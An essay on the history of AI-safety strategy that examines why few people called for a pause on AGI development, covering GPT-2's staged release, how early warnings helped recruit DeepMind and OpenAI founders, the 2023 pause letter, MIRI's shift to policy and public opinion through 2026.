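Within weeks of announcing the company, OpenAI's founders had begun to doubt that they should share everything. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, its research director, told the others in an email that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI.

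The company first tried this in public with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns during training. OpenAI at first released only a version about a twelfth of that size, because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had trained and published a copy of the same size, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

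In the *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky ranked what a researcher can do with a result, from least to most damaging to the time left before AGI: keep it quiet, announce and demonstrate it, publish a paper on how to get it, release the code, or release the trained model. This ranking helps explain why OpenAI's delay with GPT-2 achieved so little. OpenAI held back the trained model, but it had already told everyone that a larger network of a familiar design, trained on more text, wrote much better prose. In Bostrom's terms, it withheld the data but published the idea. Headlines about an AI too dangerous to release then drew attention to that idea.

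The staged release was still useful practice, and the harms it was meant to prevent were much smaller than extinction. But the release shows how hard it is for a company to keep a secret while taking credit for it. Yudkowsky thought that if 150 people at a company knew something, some would eventually tell outsiders over a beer.

### What governments might hear

The fear of political backlash was older. In his 2013 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik recalled a friend's objection that governments might start an AI arms race earlier if people talked about one. He took the objection seriously enough to consider promoting international cooperation without saying why he was promoting it.

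He quoted a footnote by the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They agreed that the American government would not try to prevent the creation of AI, even if it knew the risks, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to create it first.

Tomasik also reminded readers of the "unilateralist's curse". When several people each decide independently whether to publish something, the most optimistic person's judgment determines whether it gets published. If ten people know something that would do harm if published, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. The usual remedy is for people to consult one another and give weight to the group's view.

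His gut feeling was that open discussion was "not too risky". Superpowerful AI was already familiar from films, so nobody could contain the basic idea, and governments can't design inspections for a technology they don't know about. He also thought that an explicit warning about an arms race would persuade more people than a general appeal for the world to get along. Apart from his friend, he had never heard anyone criticise risk analysts for discussing arms races in public, although he admitted that people who thought it dangerous might be keeping quiet.

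Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic in September 2021. An anonymous participant in his online discussion asked whether it was hopeless to try to frighten the public so much that all AGI projects became difficult. "What does it buy us?" he replied. He expected only a short delay and a great loss of goodwill. If somebody found a way to align AGI, the public might be too frightened to let any project use it. He also expected officials to use the fear for their own purposes, arguing "that's why We must have Our AGI first". He thought a government project would be harder to influence than DeepMind.

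Public opposition to the genetic modification of humans did not reassure him. He thought it had driven the science abroad and made no exception for beneficial uses. He concluded that public fear is powerful and that nobody can steer it.

That is a fair warning to anyone with a clever plan for managing public opinion. But a pause requires less control over public opinion than he assumed, because a campaign for one can succeed even if people oppose good and bad AGI projects alike. He also objected that the strategy had no "visualized victorious endgame", but he had said at the start of the same conversation that he saw no way out through hard work on alignment either, so the objection applied equally to his own strategy. He did say he was not dismissing the idea of public fear altogether.

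### Whether the warnings recruited builders

The best evidence that publicity did harm comes from the history of DeepMind and OpenAI.

In 2010 Demis Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. According to *DeepMind and Google*, a profile in the magazine *1843*, he had spent a year trying to get an invitation. His talk argued that AI researchers should learn from how the brain works, and the name DeepMind appeared in public for the first time in a corner of his opening slide. He used the lecture as a pretext to get a minute with the investor Peter Thiel.

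Hassabis met Thiel at a party at Thiel's house. Business Insider, citing *The New York Times*, reports that Hassabis knew Thiel loved chess and had prepared a remark about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. Thiel agreed to meet Hassabis and his cofounders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the next day, and later invested about $2.25 million. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares list the introduction among the effects of MIRI's work that they now regard with "ambivalence or regret".

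Hagey (2025) reports in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Yudkowsky also had a profound effect on Thiel's early investments in AI and inspired one of DeepMind's cofounders. Jaan Tallinn also invested in DeepMind, and his fund ended up owning about 1 per cent of the company.

Elon Musk was another early investor who feared AI. A LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, says that Musk may have prompted Google to buy DeepMind by boasting about his investment to Larry Page, Google's cofounder. If so, his boast was a textbook attention hazard. Musk then tried to buy DeepMind himself, but Hassabis chose Google, mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power.

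The evidence about OpenAI is more direct because Musk's lawsuit against the company made some of the founders' emails public. In February 2015 Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman)* says that Altman and Musk had both read the book and met Bostrom at least once that year.

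On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking a lot about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote in the email, which is reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to build it first. The longer text in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* includes his idea for a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would hire many of the top fifty or so researchers, pay them like startup employees and give the technology to the world through a nonprofit.

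A month later Altman sent Musk a more detailed plan, which included a public letter on regulating AI. He wanted to hold the letter back until the laboratory was under way, then say he had been thinking about the subject since it started. Musk replied, "Agree on all" (Internal Tech Emails, *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*). In November Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the laboratory released any technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails that OpenAI has published.

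These emails show that Altman knew the argument about extinction, considered whether AI could be stopped, and decided within two sentences that it could not. He then used the danger as a reason to build AI himself. In 2023 he went further and said Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Altman was teasing a critic, so the remark shouldn't be taken entirely at face value, but it fits what he had written in 2015.

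Altman's reasoning also depended on the belief, shared by most of the people warning about AI, that nobody could stop it. If they had spent the previous ten years developing a serious plan for a halt, he would at least have had a plan to reject. He might still have rejected it, since he had commercial and personal reasons to start a laboratory. But keeping quiet about a pause did nothing to prevent recruitment, because people in the field had already told ambitious people, through conferences and books, how powerful AI could become.

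### Would others have done it anyway?

Some historians of technology doubt that removing any one inventor would make much difference. Several people were close to inventing the telephone, and Alexander Graham Bell is famous partly because he reached the patent office first. In an online debate about what would happen if the leading AI laboratories closed, one participant argued that individuals matter especially little in AI, because modern methods became possible only when large clusters of processors became affordable. Anyone who wanted to prevent AI would therefore have to restrict the hardware.

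The history of neural networks supports this. The network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012 came from the University of Toronto, and Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017. Neither group was working to prevent harm from superintelligence. Hassabis had also decided to start DeepMind before he met Thiel, so the conference helped him get funding but didn't give him the idea.

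Another participant replied that the right comparison is with the Manhattan Project, which needed a vision, leaders, money and many talented people in the same place. In the 2010s AGI was nearly taboo among AI researchers, who had seen earlier waves of excitement end badly, and there was no obvious market for it. The people who pursued it anyway were believers, and many of them had got their beliefs from the same small group of writers. Without them, companies might have reached AGI by a more roundabout path, perhaps decades later.

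A delay of a few years seems more plausible than one of decades. Once hardware was cheap enough, somebody would have noticed that larger language models worked better, and a company that could sell the results would have kept developing them. AGI companies also needed early funding from people who didn't expect quick returns, and much of it came from people who feared AI. According to OpenAI (2024), its nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so Musk's share was at most a third.

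The warnings had a clearer effect on the number of competitors. Altman wanted a rival to Google because he distrusted Google with AGI, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI with similar worries about safety. Hagey also mentions that Thiel and Altman discussed DeepMind's progress. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams usually make a disaster more likely, and knowing how far rivals have got can do the same. Talk of superintelligence therefore probably made the race more crowded and more dangerous, even if it brought AGI only a little closer.

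### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called for a six-month pause and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but that seems to have been its plan already. In the same month Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory to speed up its AI work. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared. Hagy (2023) reported in *Fortune* that by July Musk and Altman were competing to build superintelligence while both warning that AI could wipe out humanity.

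Musk's behaviour again looks like recruitment, but the timing makes it hard to blame the letter for the race. ChatGPT had gained an enormous number of users within weeks of its release, and Microsoft had announced in January that it would invest billions of dollars more in OpenAI. Google and its competitors learned what AI was worth from a product anyone could try, months before the letter's warning.

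In his *TIME* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky explained that he had not signed the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. When the article appeared on a forum, one reader replied that if people needed a thirty-year delay, they might as well enjoy AGI while they could, because such a delay was impossible. In this small example, a warning persuaded someone of the danger but left them less willing to do anything about it.

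Other responses were more encouraging. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In November, less than eight months after the letter, Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park where the United States, China and more than twenty other countries jointly acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. They did not agree to stop building it, but by then the letter had not led to any obvious national project to build AGI.

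### MIRI changes its mind

The response surprised MIRI. MIRI (2024) said in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that it had lost hope that technical solutions would arrive in time and had become more hopeful about governments. It now put policy and communication ahead of research. Its main policy aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. As a fallback, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to impose a halt later.

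Part of the reason was GPT-4, which impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected and made them think AGI might need few further inventions. The other part was how people reacted. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and many readers who knew nothing about the subject responded sensibly. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a United States Senate forum, which majority leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this at the beginning of 2023.

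MIRI's expectations were still low. Bourgon described such policy efforts as "very unlikely to save us", though better than any other plan MIRI knew of. Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the new emphasis. She expected more from technical arguments aimed at scientific advisers, regulators and the people running laboratories than from philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A reader worried that if alignment research seemed to make progress over the next few years, MIRI would lose credibility and be unable to change its message.

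MIRI's *Communications Strategy* (May 2024) was a sharp departure from "nondisclosed-by-default". It aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development everywhere. Advisers had told the new communications team to be more diplomatic, but the team refused because many organisations already offered a watered-down message while privately agreeing with MIRI, because audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and because only the full message would justify the drastic laws a shutdown would require. The team also asked people who had known about the danger for years, but had mostly discussed it with other insiders, to tell their friends and families.

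MIRI accordingly hired for its communications team. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) described the team as finishing one round of hiring and expecting to grow a good deal more, and the team's MIRI recap of 2024 called this growth a major focus.

The strategy had mentioned plans for a short book, and in September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. The following month the Future of Life Institute released a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a conditional pause, banning the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the institute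 published alongside the statement, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever.

### Public opinion in 2026

Public attention rose again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the one-sentence statement of 2023, covered the reaction in its newsletter, *AISN #81* (September 2026). It reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, though he considered current models low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October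 2026). Robinson called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, published an October poll under the title *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

It is difficult to tell how much of this concern came from the warnings. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023. The open letter, the extinction statement and Yudkowsky's article were all published in those eight months. But most people also first encountered ChatGPT in that period, and they may have been thinking about their jobs or their children's homework. The share was still about 50 per cent in 2025, after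 two more years of warnings.

Still, these polls contradict one of Yudkowsky's fears from 2021. He expected a campaign to use up a tremendous amount of goodwill, but most people already wanted AI to develop more slowly. Such a campaign mostly risked losing the goodwill of AI companies, and by late 2026 some of their employees were asking for training to stop.

### How much harm publicity can still do

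Technical leakage did happen, mostly through openly published work. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, described a way to train AI on human preferences. People compare two outputs, and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. The researchers meant it as a step towards alignment. In 2022 OpenAI used it to teach GPT-3 to follow instructions, and people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model. ChatGPT relied on the same method, which probably did more for commercial AI than anything MIRI kept private.

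Today the basic method for building a large language model is in textbooks, and companies guard their recent improvements for commercial reasons. A safety researcher who finds a much more efficient way to train AI should still keep it secret, especially if a cap on compute might one day depend on that secrecy. A pause would create a new risk of leaks, because inspectors would see the methods of several competing laboratories and could pass them on. But none of this is a reason to keep quiet about wanting a pause.

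Recruitment was the most harmful of the three before 2022, but there is now little left to prevent. Every large technology company knows what AGI might be worth, and investors hear about it from the companies themselves, so one more warning is unlikely to give anybody the idea of building it. Still, the history of DeepMind and OpenAI suggests taking some care over what a warning encourages people to do. Somebody who hears that a good team must get there first may decide to start one, sincerely believing that theirs is the good team.

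Political backlash remains the most serious danger. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. That July the administration called its AI plan *Winning the Race*, a slogan Yudkowsky had predicted almost word for word.

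He was probably wrong about where it would come from. The commission's main concern was competition with China, and Vance was dismissing fears about safety rather than responding to them. Politicians who do take loss of control seriously, such as Andy Burnham, have mostly asked for international rules. At least one important exception is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI. In a widely read series of essays in June 2024, he argued that superintelligence was near and dangerous, and that the United States therefore had to build it before China.

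His argument and MIRI's start from nearly the same forecast, but he expected that the winner could control what it built. Officials who believe that superintelligence will obey its owner have a reason to race, so a campaign for a pause has to persuade governments that even the winner would lose control, which would give them a reason to seek a treaty instead. The companies that could build superintelligence have a strong interest in telling governments otherwise.

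## Do the three assumptions explain why so few people asked for a pause?

If assumptions about cheap computing, a fast takeoff and the risks of publicity kept people from considering a pause, people who held none of them should have considered one. Wei Dai raised this objection in the discussion where the assumptions were first listed. Paul Christiano, who was prominent on LessWrong, did not hold them. As neural networks improved during the 2010s, more safety researchers adopted similar views, including people at DeepMind and OpenAI. None of them campaigned for a pause before 2022.

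### Who believed what

Christiano's writing from the time doesn't fit this explanation well. In his 2018 essay on takeoff, he predicted years of unusually fast economic growth before the most extreme changes. He also published much of his alignment research, so he can't have been very afraid of leaks.

In October 2023, Christiano wrote that a long, global and well-enforced halt, including on some computing hardware, would reduce the risk significantly if the whole world wanted it. He did not expect governments to agree without much clearer evidence of danger. He also shared the common worry that a pause in the West alone might do harm, which does not depend on beliefs about takeoff or publicity. He wrote this five years after his essay, so it is only weak evidence of what he thought in 2018.

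Other people held some of the assumptions and asked for restraint anyway. The table includes lc, a pseudonymous LessWrong user whose April 2022 post started much of the debate.

| Person | Would AGI need scarce chips? | Would there be a clear warning? | Asked for a halt or slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Joy, 2000 | No, knowledge would be enough | No | Yes |
| Paul Christiano, 2018 | Probably | Probably, for several years | No |
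| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2021 | Not for long | No | No |
| lc, April 2022 | Ideas mattered more | Did not say | Yes |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, March 2023 | For the time being | No | Yes |

The assumptions may still have made people less likely to ask for a pause. The person who proposed them thought they worked as background habits, and habits can persist after people drop the beliefs behind them. A researcher who joined the field in 2018 found alignment teams to work in and funders for alignment research, but no organisation working towards a pause. That researcher could adopt Christiano's view of takeoff without asking whether the field's strategy should change too. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because it predicts that even people who had dropped the assumptions would not ask for a pause.

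### April 2022

The dates don't fit this explanation very well either. Christiano's essay and OpenAI's figures on training compute appeared in the first half of 2018, and the scaling laws and GPT-3 followed in 2020. The first open push to slow AI down came in April 2022, two to four years later and almost eight months before ChatGPT.

A few days earlier, on 1 April, Yudkowsky had announced on LessWrong that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". The title was an April Fool's joke, but his despair was real. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and that people should concentrate on improving humanity's chances of survival, however slightly. He measured "dignity" by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so doubling the odds from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 earns as much dignity as doubling them from even to two to one.

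Yudkowsky did not ask for a pause in this post. He repeated his view that if DeepMind and Anthropic held back, Facebook would destroy the world about a year later. Jeffrey Ladish replied in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that he found the framing demotivating even if the outlook was as bad as Yudkowsky thought.

Three days after Yudkowsky's post, lc compared the field with Israel, which builds defences against a future Iranian nuclear missile but also tries to delay Iran's programme, for example by persuading its scientists to defect. People who feared AGI were working almost entirely on the defences. lc wanted an organisation that would try to talk researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere into stopping. lc had already tried this with EleutherAI, a collective that released large language models to the public. After about an hour of polite argument in its chat room, some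 members admitted to a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing exciting results.

lc had not given up the idea that compute was beyond anyone's control. In the comments, lc wrote that AGI would probably come from a combination of more computing power, "which we can't really control", and insights from a few top laboratories. Campaigners could still try to slow the insights. The argument for doing so rested on despair about alignment: the less hope people had of solving it, the more effort they should put into delay.

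Within a day Rafael Harth criticised MIRI along similar lines in *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*. Harth found it strange for anyone to be 99 per cent sure that an approach would fail and still advise everybody to stick to it. Harth was bothered most that people had not even discussed the alternatives. One reply to such proposals was that campaigners should first seek a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, and try AGI afterwards. Harth answered that alignment researchers had never put off the rest of their own problem until someone solved an easy version. If a ban on the virus research took eight years, it might come too late to help with AI.

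A commenter on Harth's post took the reply to mean that MIRI had considered a ban on AI research and judged it practically impossible. If the commenter interpreted MIRI's position correctly, MIRI rejected a ban because it doubted governments, and hidden assumptions about technology did not keep it from considering one.

Katja Grace's essay for AI Impacts came out in December, three weeks after ChatGPT, but she had been arguing about the subject for many months. peterhartree (2022), in *Katja Grace*, shared the essay on another forum and quoted her remark that people had "like eighteen reasons to dismiss this idea out of hand". Grace thought people considered avoiding work that sped AI up and planned for restraint at some later stage, but rarely considered trying to slow AI down now.

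A later reviewer guessed that Grace's essay had been very influential, and recalled a large shift in people's strategies around the time it appeared. ChatGPT came out at nearly the same time, so nobody can say how much of the shift the essay caused. lc's post is more likely to have come first. Another reviewer called that post "blindingly obvious" and said the subject had been outside the range of acceptable opinion for too long.

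### Yudkowsky asks for a worldwide halt

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published on 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold and cap the compute anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. He might have allowed an exception for AI trained only on biology, but would have dropped it at once if it complicated matters. He thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years.

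Nine months earlier, in a June 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster that AI Impacts quotes, he had written that restraint by the leading developers would only delay the end unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth. He gave this as a reason why people could not simply decide against building AGI, but in 2023 he asked governments to attempt something close to such a stop.

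His view of takeoff had not softened much. He wrote in TIME that the important thresholds might not be obvious and that a lab could conceivably cross one without noticing. But he had heard from friends that people outside the industry often reacted to the danger by saying "maybe we should not build AGI, then." This gave him "a tiny flash of hope". Of the three assumptions, the fear of talking to the public had weakened most by then.

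Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about whether this hope was justified. One reader sent the article to four friends who did not work on AI. One friend found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but trusted the experts enough to favour slowing down drastically. Another also wanted safeguards but thought the article overwrought. Other readers expected the article to alienate people who might have worked on alignment. One, who put the chance of doom below 20 per cent, said it was insane to risk nuclear war by threatening to bomb Chinese data centres.

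### Distant dates and hopes for alignment

One rival explanation is that AGI seemed too far away to campaign about, and documents from the period support this. In the 2016 survey that Yudkowsky cited in his fire alarm essay, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task by about 2061. However, the date was 2059 in a similar survey in 2022, so most researchers' expectations had hardly changed by the time the first calls for delay appeared.

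The people most worried about AI expected advanced AI sooner, and their forecasts did change. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, wrote in 2016 that there was at least a 10 per cent chance of "transformative" AI within twenty years. Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022. A reader of lc's post had moved their forecast from about 2040 to about 2030.

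That reader had discussed the idea of openly opposing AI research with various people for about five years, and had argued against it for most of that time. The reader argued that governments were struggling to limit emissions even though climate scientists were almost unanimous, whereas the only recognised experts on AGI worked in the industry, as if oil engineers were the only authorities on the climate. Campaigners therefore had to win these experts over before calling for bans. The reader had also assumed that a ban would get easier as AGI approached, because alarming demonstrations would alert people to the danger.

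This is a recollection, but it is detailed and dates from when opinion was changing. It also directly contradicts the assumption of a sudden takeoff. Someone who expected years of alarming demonstrations had a reason to wait for them.

Confidence that researchers could solve alignment is another explanation with good documentary support. MIRI's 2017 strategy relied on it. In the "Death with Dignity" post, Yudkowsky recalled working hardest when the chance of survival seemed about 50 per cent. MIRI's main research programme had largely failed by December 2020, and MIRI recounts that by late 2021 Yudkowsky found the situation "incredibly grim". lc's post followed within months, so its timing fits this loss of confidence much better than it fits the changes in opinion about compute and takeoff.

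Hope for alignment can also explain why Christiano did not ask for a pause, which the three assumptions cannot. In April 2023 he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 per cent. Someone with that estimate can reasonably spend a career on alignment research, and may think a worldwide halt is warranted only in a more desperate situation.

Giving up on alignment does not explain why Yudkowsky waited until 2023 to ask for a halt, because he had already given up by 2021. In between, he still thought that governments and the public would not listen, or would respond badly. Losing hope in the original plan seems to have made people look for alternatives, but they also had to believe that one might work.

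### Money and friendship

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. The foundation said it expected the main benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI, and Karnofsky took a seat on the company's board. It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who also advised the foundation. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, and both Amodeis later helped found Anthropic.

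Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million that year, an eighth of what it gave OpenAI. It also had a seat on OpenAI's board, so it would have found it hard to pay for a campaign to shut OpenAI down. Anyone hoping for a grant could see which approach the largest funder preferred.

These documents prove that the ties existed, but they don't show that anybody kept quiet because of them. MIRI had far weaker ties to the companies and did not ask for a pause either. The foundation may have believed that influence from inside would do more good. In 2015 Nick Beckstead, who worked there, wrote that speeding up advanced AI "could easily result in reduced net exposure" to extreme risks, because AI could help people deal with other dangers.

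One participant in Wei Dai's discussion held Karnofsky more responsible for the AI race than anyone else mentioned there. That seems exaggerated. OpenAI was more than a year old when it received the $30 million grant, which was only about a fifth of what its nonprofit raised from donors.

Ben Landau-Taylor made a broader accusation in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay in *Palladium* magazine in January 2025. He argued that people who feared superintelligence had inspired OpenAI and other laboratories by spreading the belief that it was possible and immensely powerful, and that they were now repeating the mistake with governments. The history of DeepMind and OpenAI supports the first claim. He also describes these people as a coalition that had opposed the development of AI for decades, but until 2022 most of them were trying to get AI built safely. The failure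 of that strategy is little evidence of how a campaign against building AI would have gone.

### A small field with other skills

80,000 Hours estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide were working directly on existential risks from AI in 2022. Few of them had political experience. A reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy update suspected that MIRI had hired people largely for their technical knowledge, rationality and optimism about solving alignment, and wondered whether such people could switch to outreach.

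LessWrong also had a habit of avoiding politics. In 2007 Yudkowsky warned its future readers that "politics is the mind-killer", meaning that people stop reasoning well once they take sides. When two commenters on lc's post began to disagree about Dominic Cummings, a former adviser to the British prime minister, one of them cited the slogan and suggested dropping the subject.

Some people knew how to deal with governments. Another commenter told lc that dozens were already working on doing so at research centres in Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere. They hoped to become the experts officials would call in an emergency, when governments might accept drastic measures, as they had with the coronavirus lockdowns. The commenter suggested that officials might not trust them if they had stirred up trouble with grassroots campaigns. Lack of skill probably made the field slower to campaign, but the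 Future of Life Institute knew how to campaign and chose to target autonomous weapons.

### Motives that people seldom wrote down

In conversations, Grace heard several motives for opposing a slowdown that she did not count as good arguments. Some people wanted AGI to arrive in time to extend their own lives. Some were so grateful for what technology had done for humanity that it hurt to appear to side with the Luddites. Others found building a mind too interesting to give up, or did not want to get in the way of somebody else's project. In her experience, talk of slowing AI also made people think of sabotage or terrorism, so they dropped the subject before considering less dramatic options, such as asking laboratories to agree on when to hold a model back.

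Grace also suspected that some people treat every force as either zero or unlimited. They assume that a temporary delay, or a regulation with any gaps, is useless. She admitted that this might be unfair, but Yudkowsky's 2021 dismissal of a few extra months or years is a fairly good example of such thinking.

People who changed their minds about AI kept their attachment to technology. One reviewer of Grace's essay, who considered it one of the most important posts of 2022, still believed that technological progress was the main reason for humanity's success and that there should be a strong presumption against stopping it. The reviewer worried that popular arguments for slowing AI, such as lost jobs or violated copyright, would also count against many harmless technologies.

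lc originally wrote that the whole subject was "taboo". Some commenters agreed, and one compared the feeling to the embarrassment of asking a stranger a silly question. Others had discussed the idea for years without feeling inhibited. lc conceded that the word was too strong, and the post now says "quasi-taboo". AI Impacts adopts the milder word, but Grace points out that a near taboo would need an explanation of its own. It describes the silence better than it explains it.

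Nearly all the evidence for these motives comes from people's recollections. Looking back on *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy* after a year, its writer recalled that people had rejected the idea for some good reasons and many that later "looked pretty dumb". That may be true, but people who have changed their minds tend to remember the other side's worst arguments. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a commenter described online exchanges with Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger from around 2016 to 2018, then looked them up and found that some important details were wrong. Recollections of private conversations from those years can't be checked this way, because there is no record of them.

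### Nothing to pause

A participant in Wei Dai's discussion offered a simpler explanation, that calling for a pause only makes sense once a race is under way. This fits the years before 2010, when no large company was trying to build AGI, but it fits the later years much less well. By May 2015, seven years before lc's post, Sam Altman was proposing a laboratory to build AGI before Google did, so a race had begun or was about to.

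Some people did carry out parts of the preparation that Wei Dai listed in reply:

| Suggested preparation | What happened before 2022 |
|---|---|
| Say openly that alignment might fail and a pause might be needed | Many people discussed failure, but few connected it with a pause |
| Discourage plans for one group to build a world-changing AI without wide consent | MIRI and Ben Goertzel made such plans themselves |
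| Discuss politics and social movements on LessWrong | The forum mostly avoided politics |
| Study how to coordinate a pause and what would stand in the way | Shulman and Armstrong examined treaties in 2011, and others studied races |
| Persuade prominent AI researchers and have them warn the public | The Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell began around 2015 |
| Build up money, people and institutions for a pause | Money and people went mainly to alignment research |

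The other participant replied that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had covered some of these, and that MIRI and the Future of Life Institute had done others. That is partly right, and it helps explain how quickly the field moved once opinion changed. By 2023 the Future of Life Institute had contacts and experience from its earlier letters, and MIRI was an established organisation that could shift towards policy.

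Most of what was missing would have cost little, and people who expected a sudden takeoff had the most reason to do it early.
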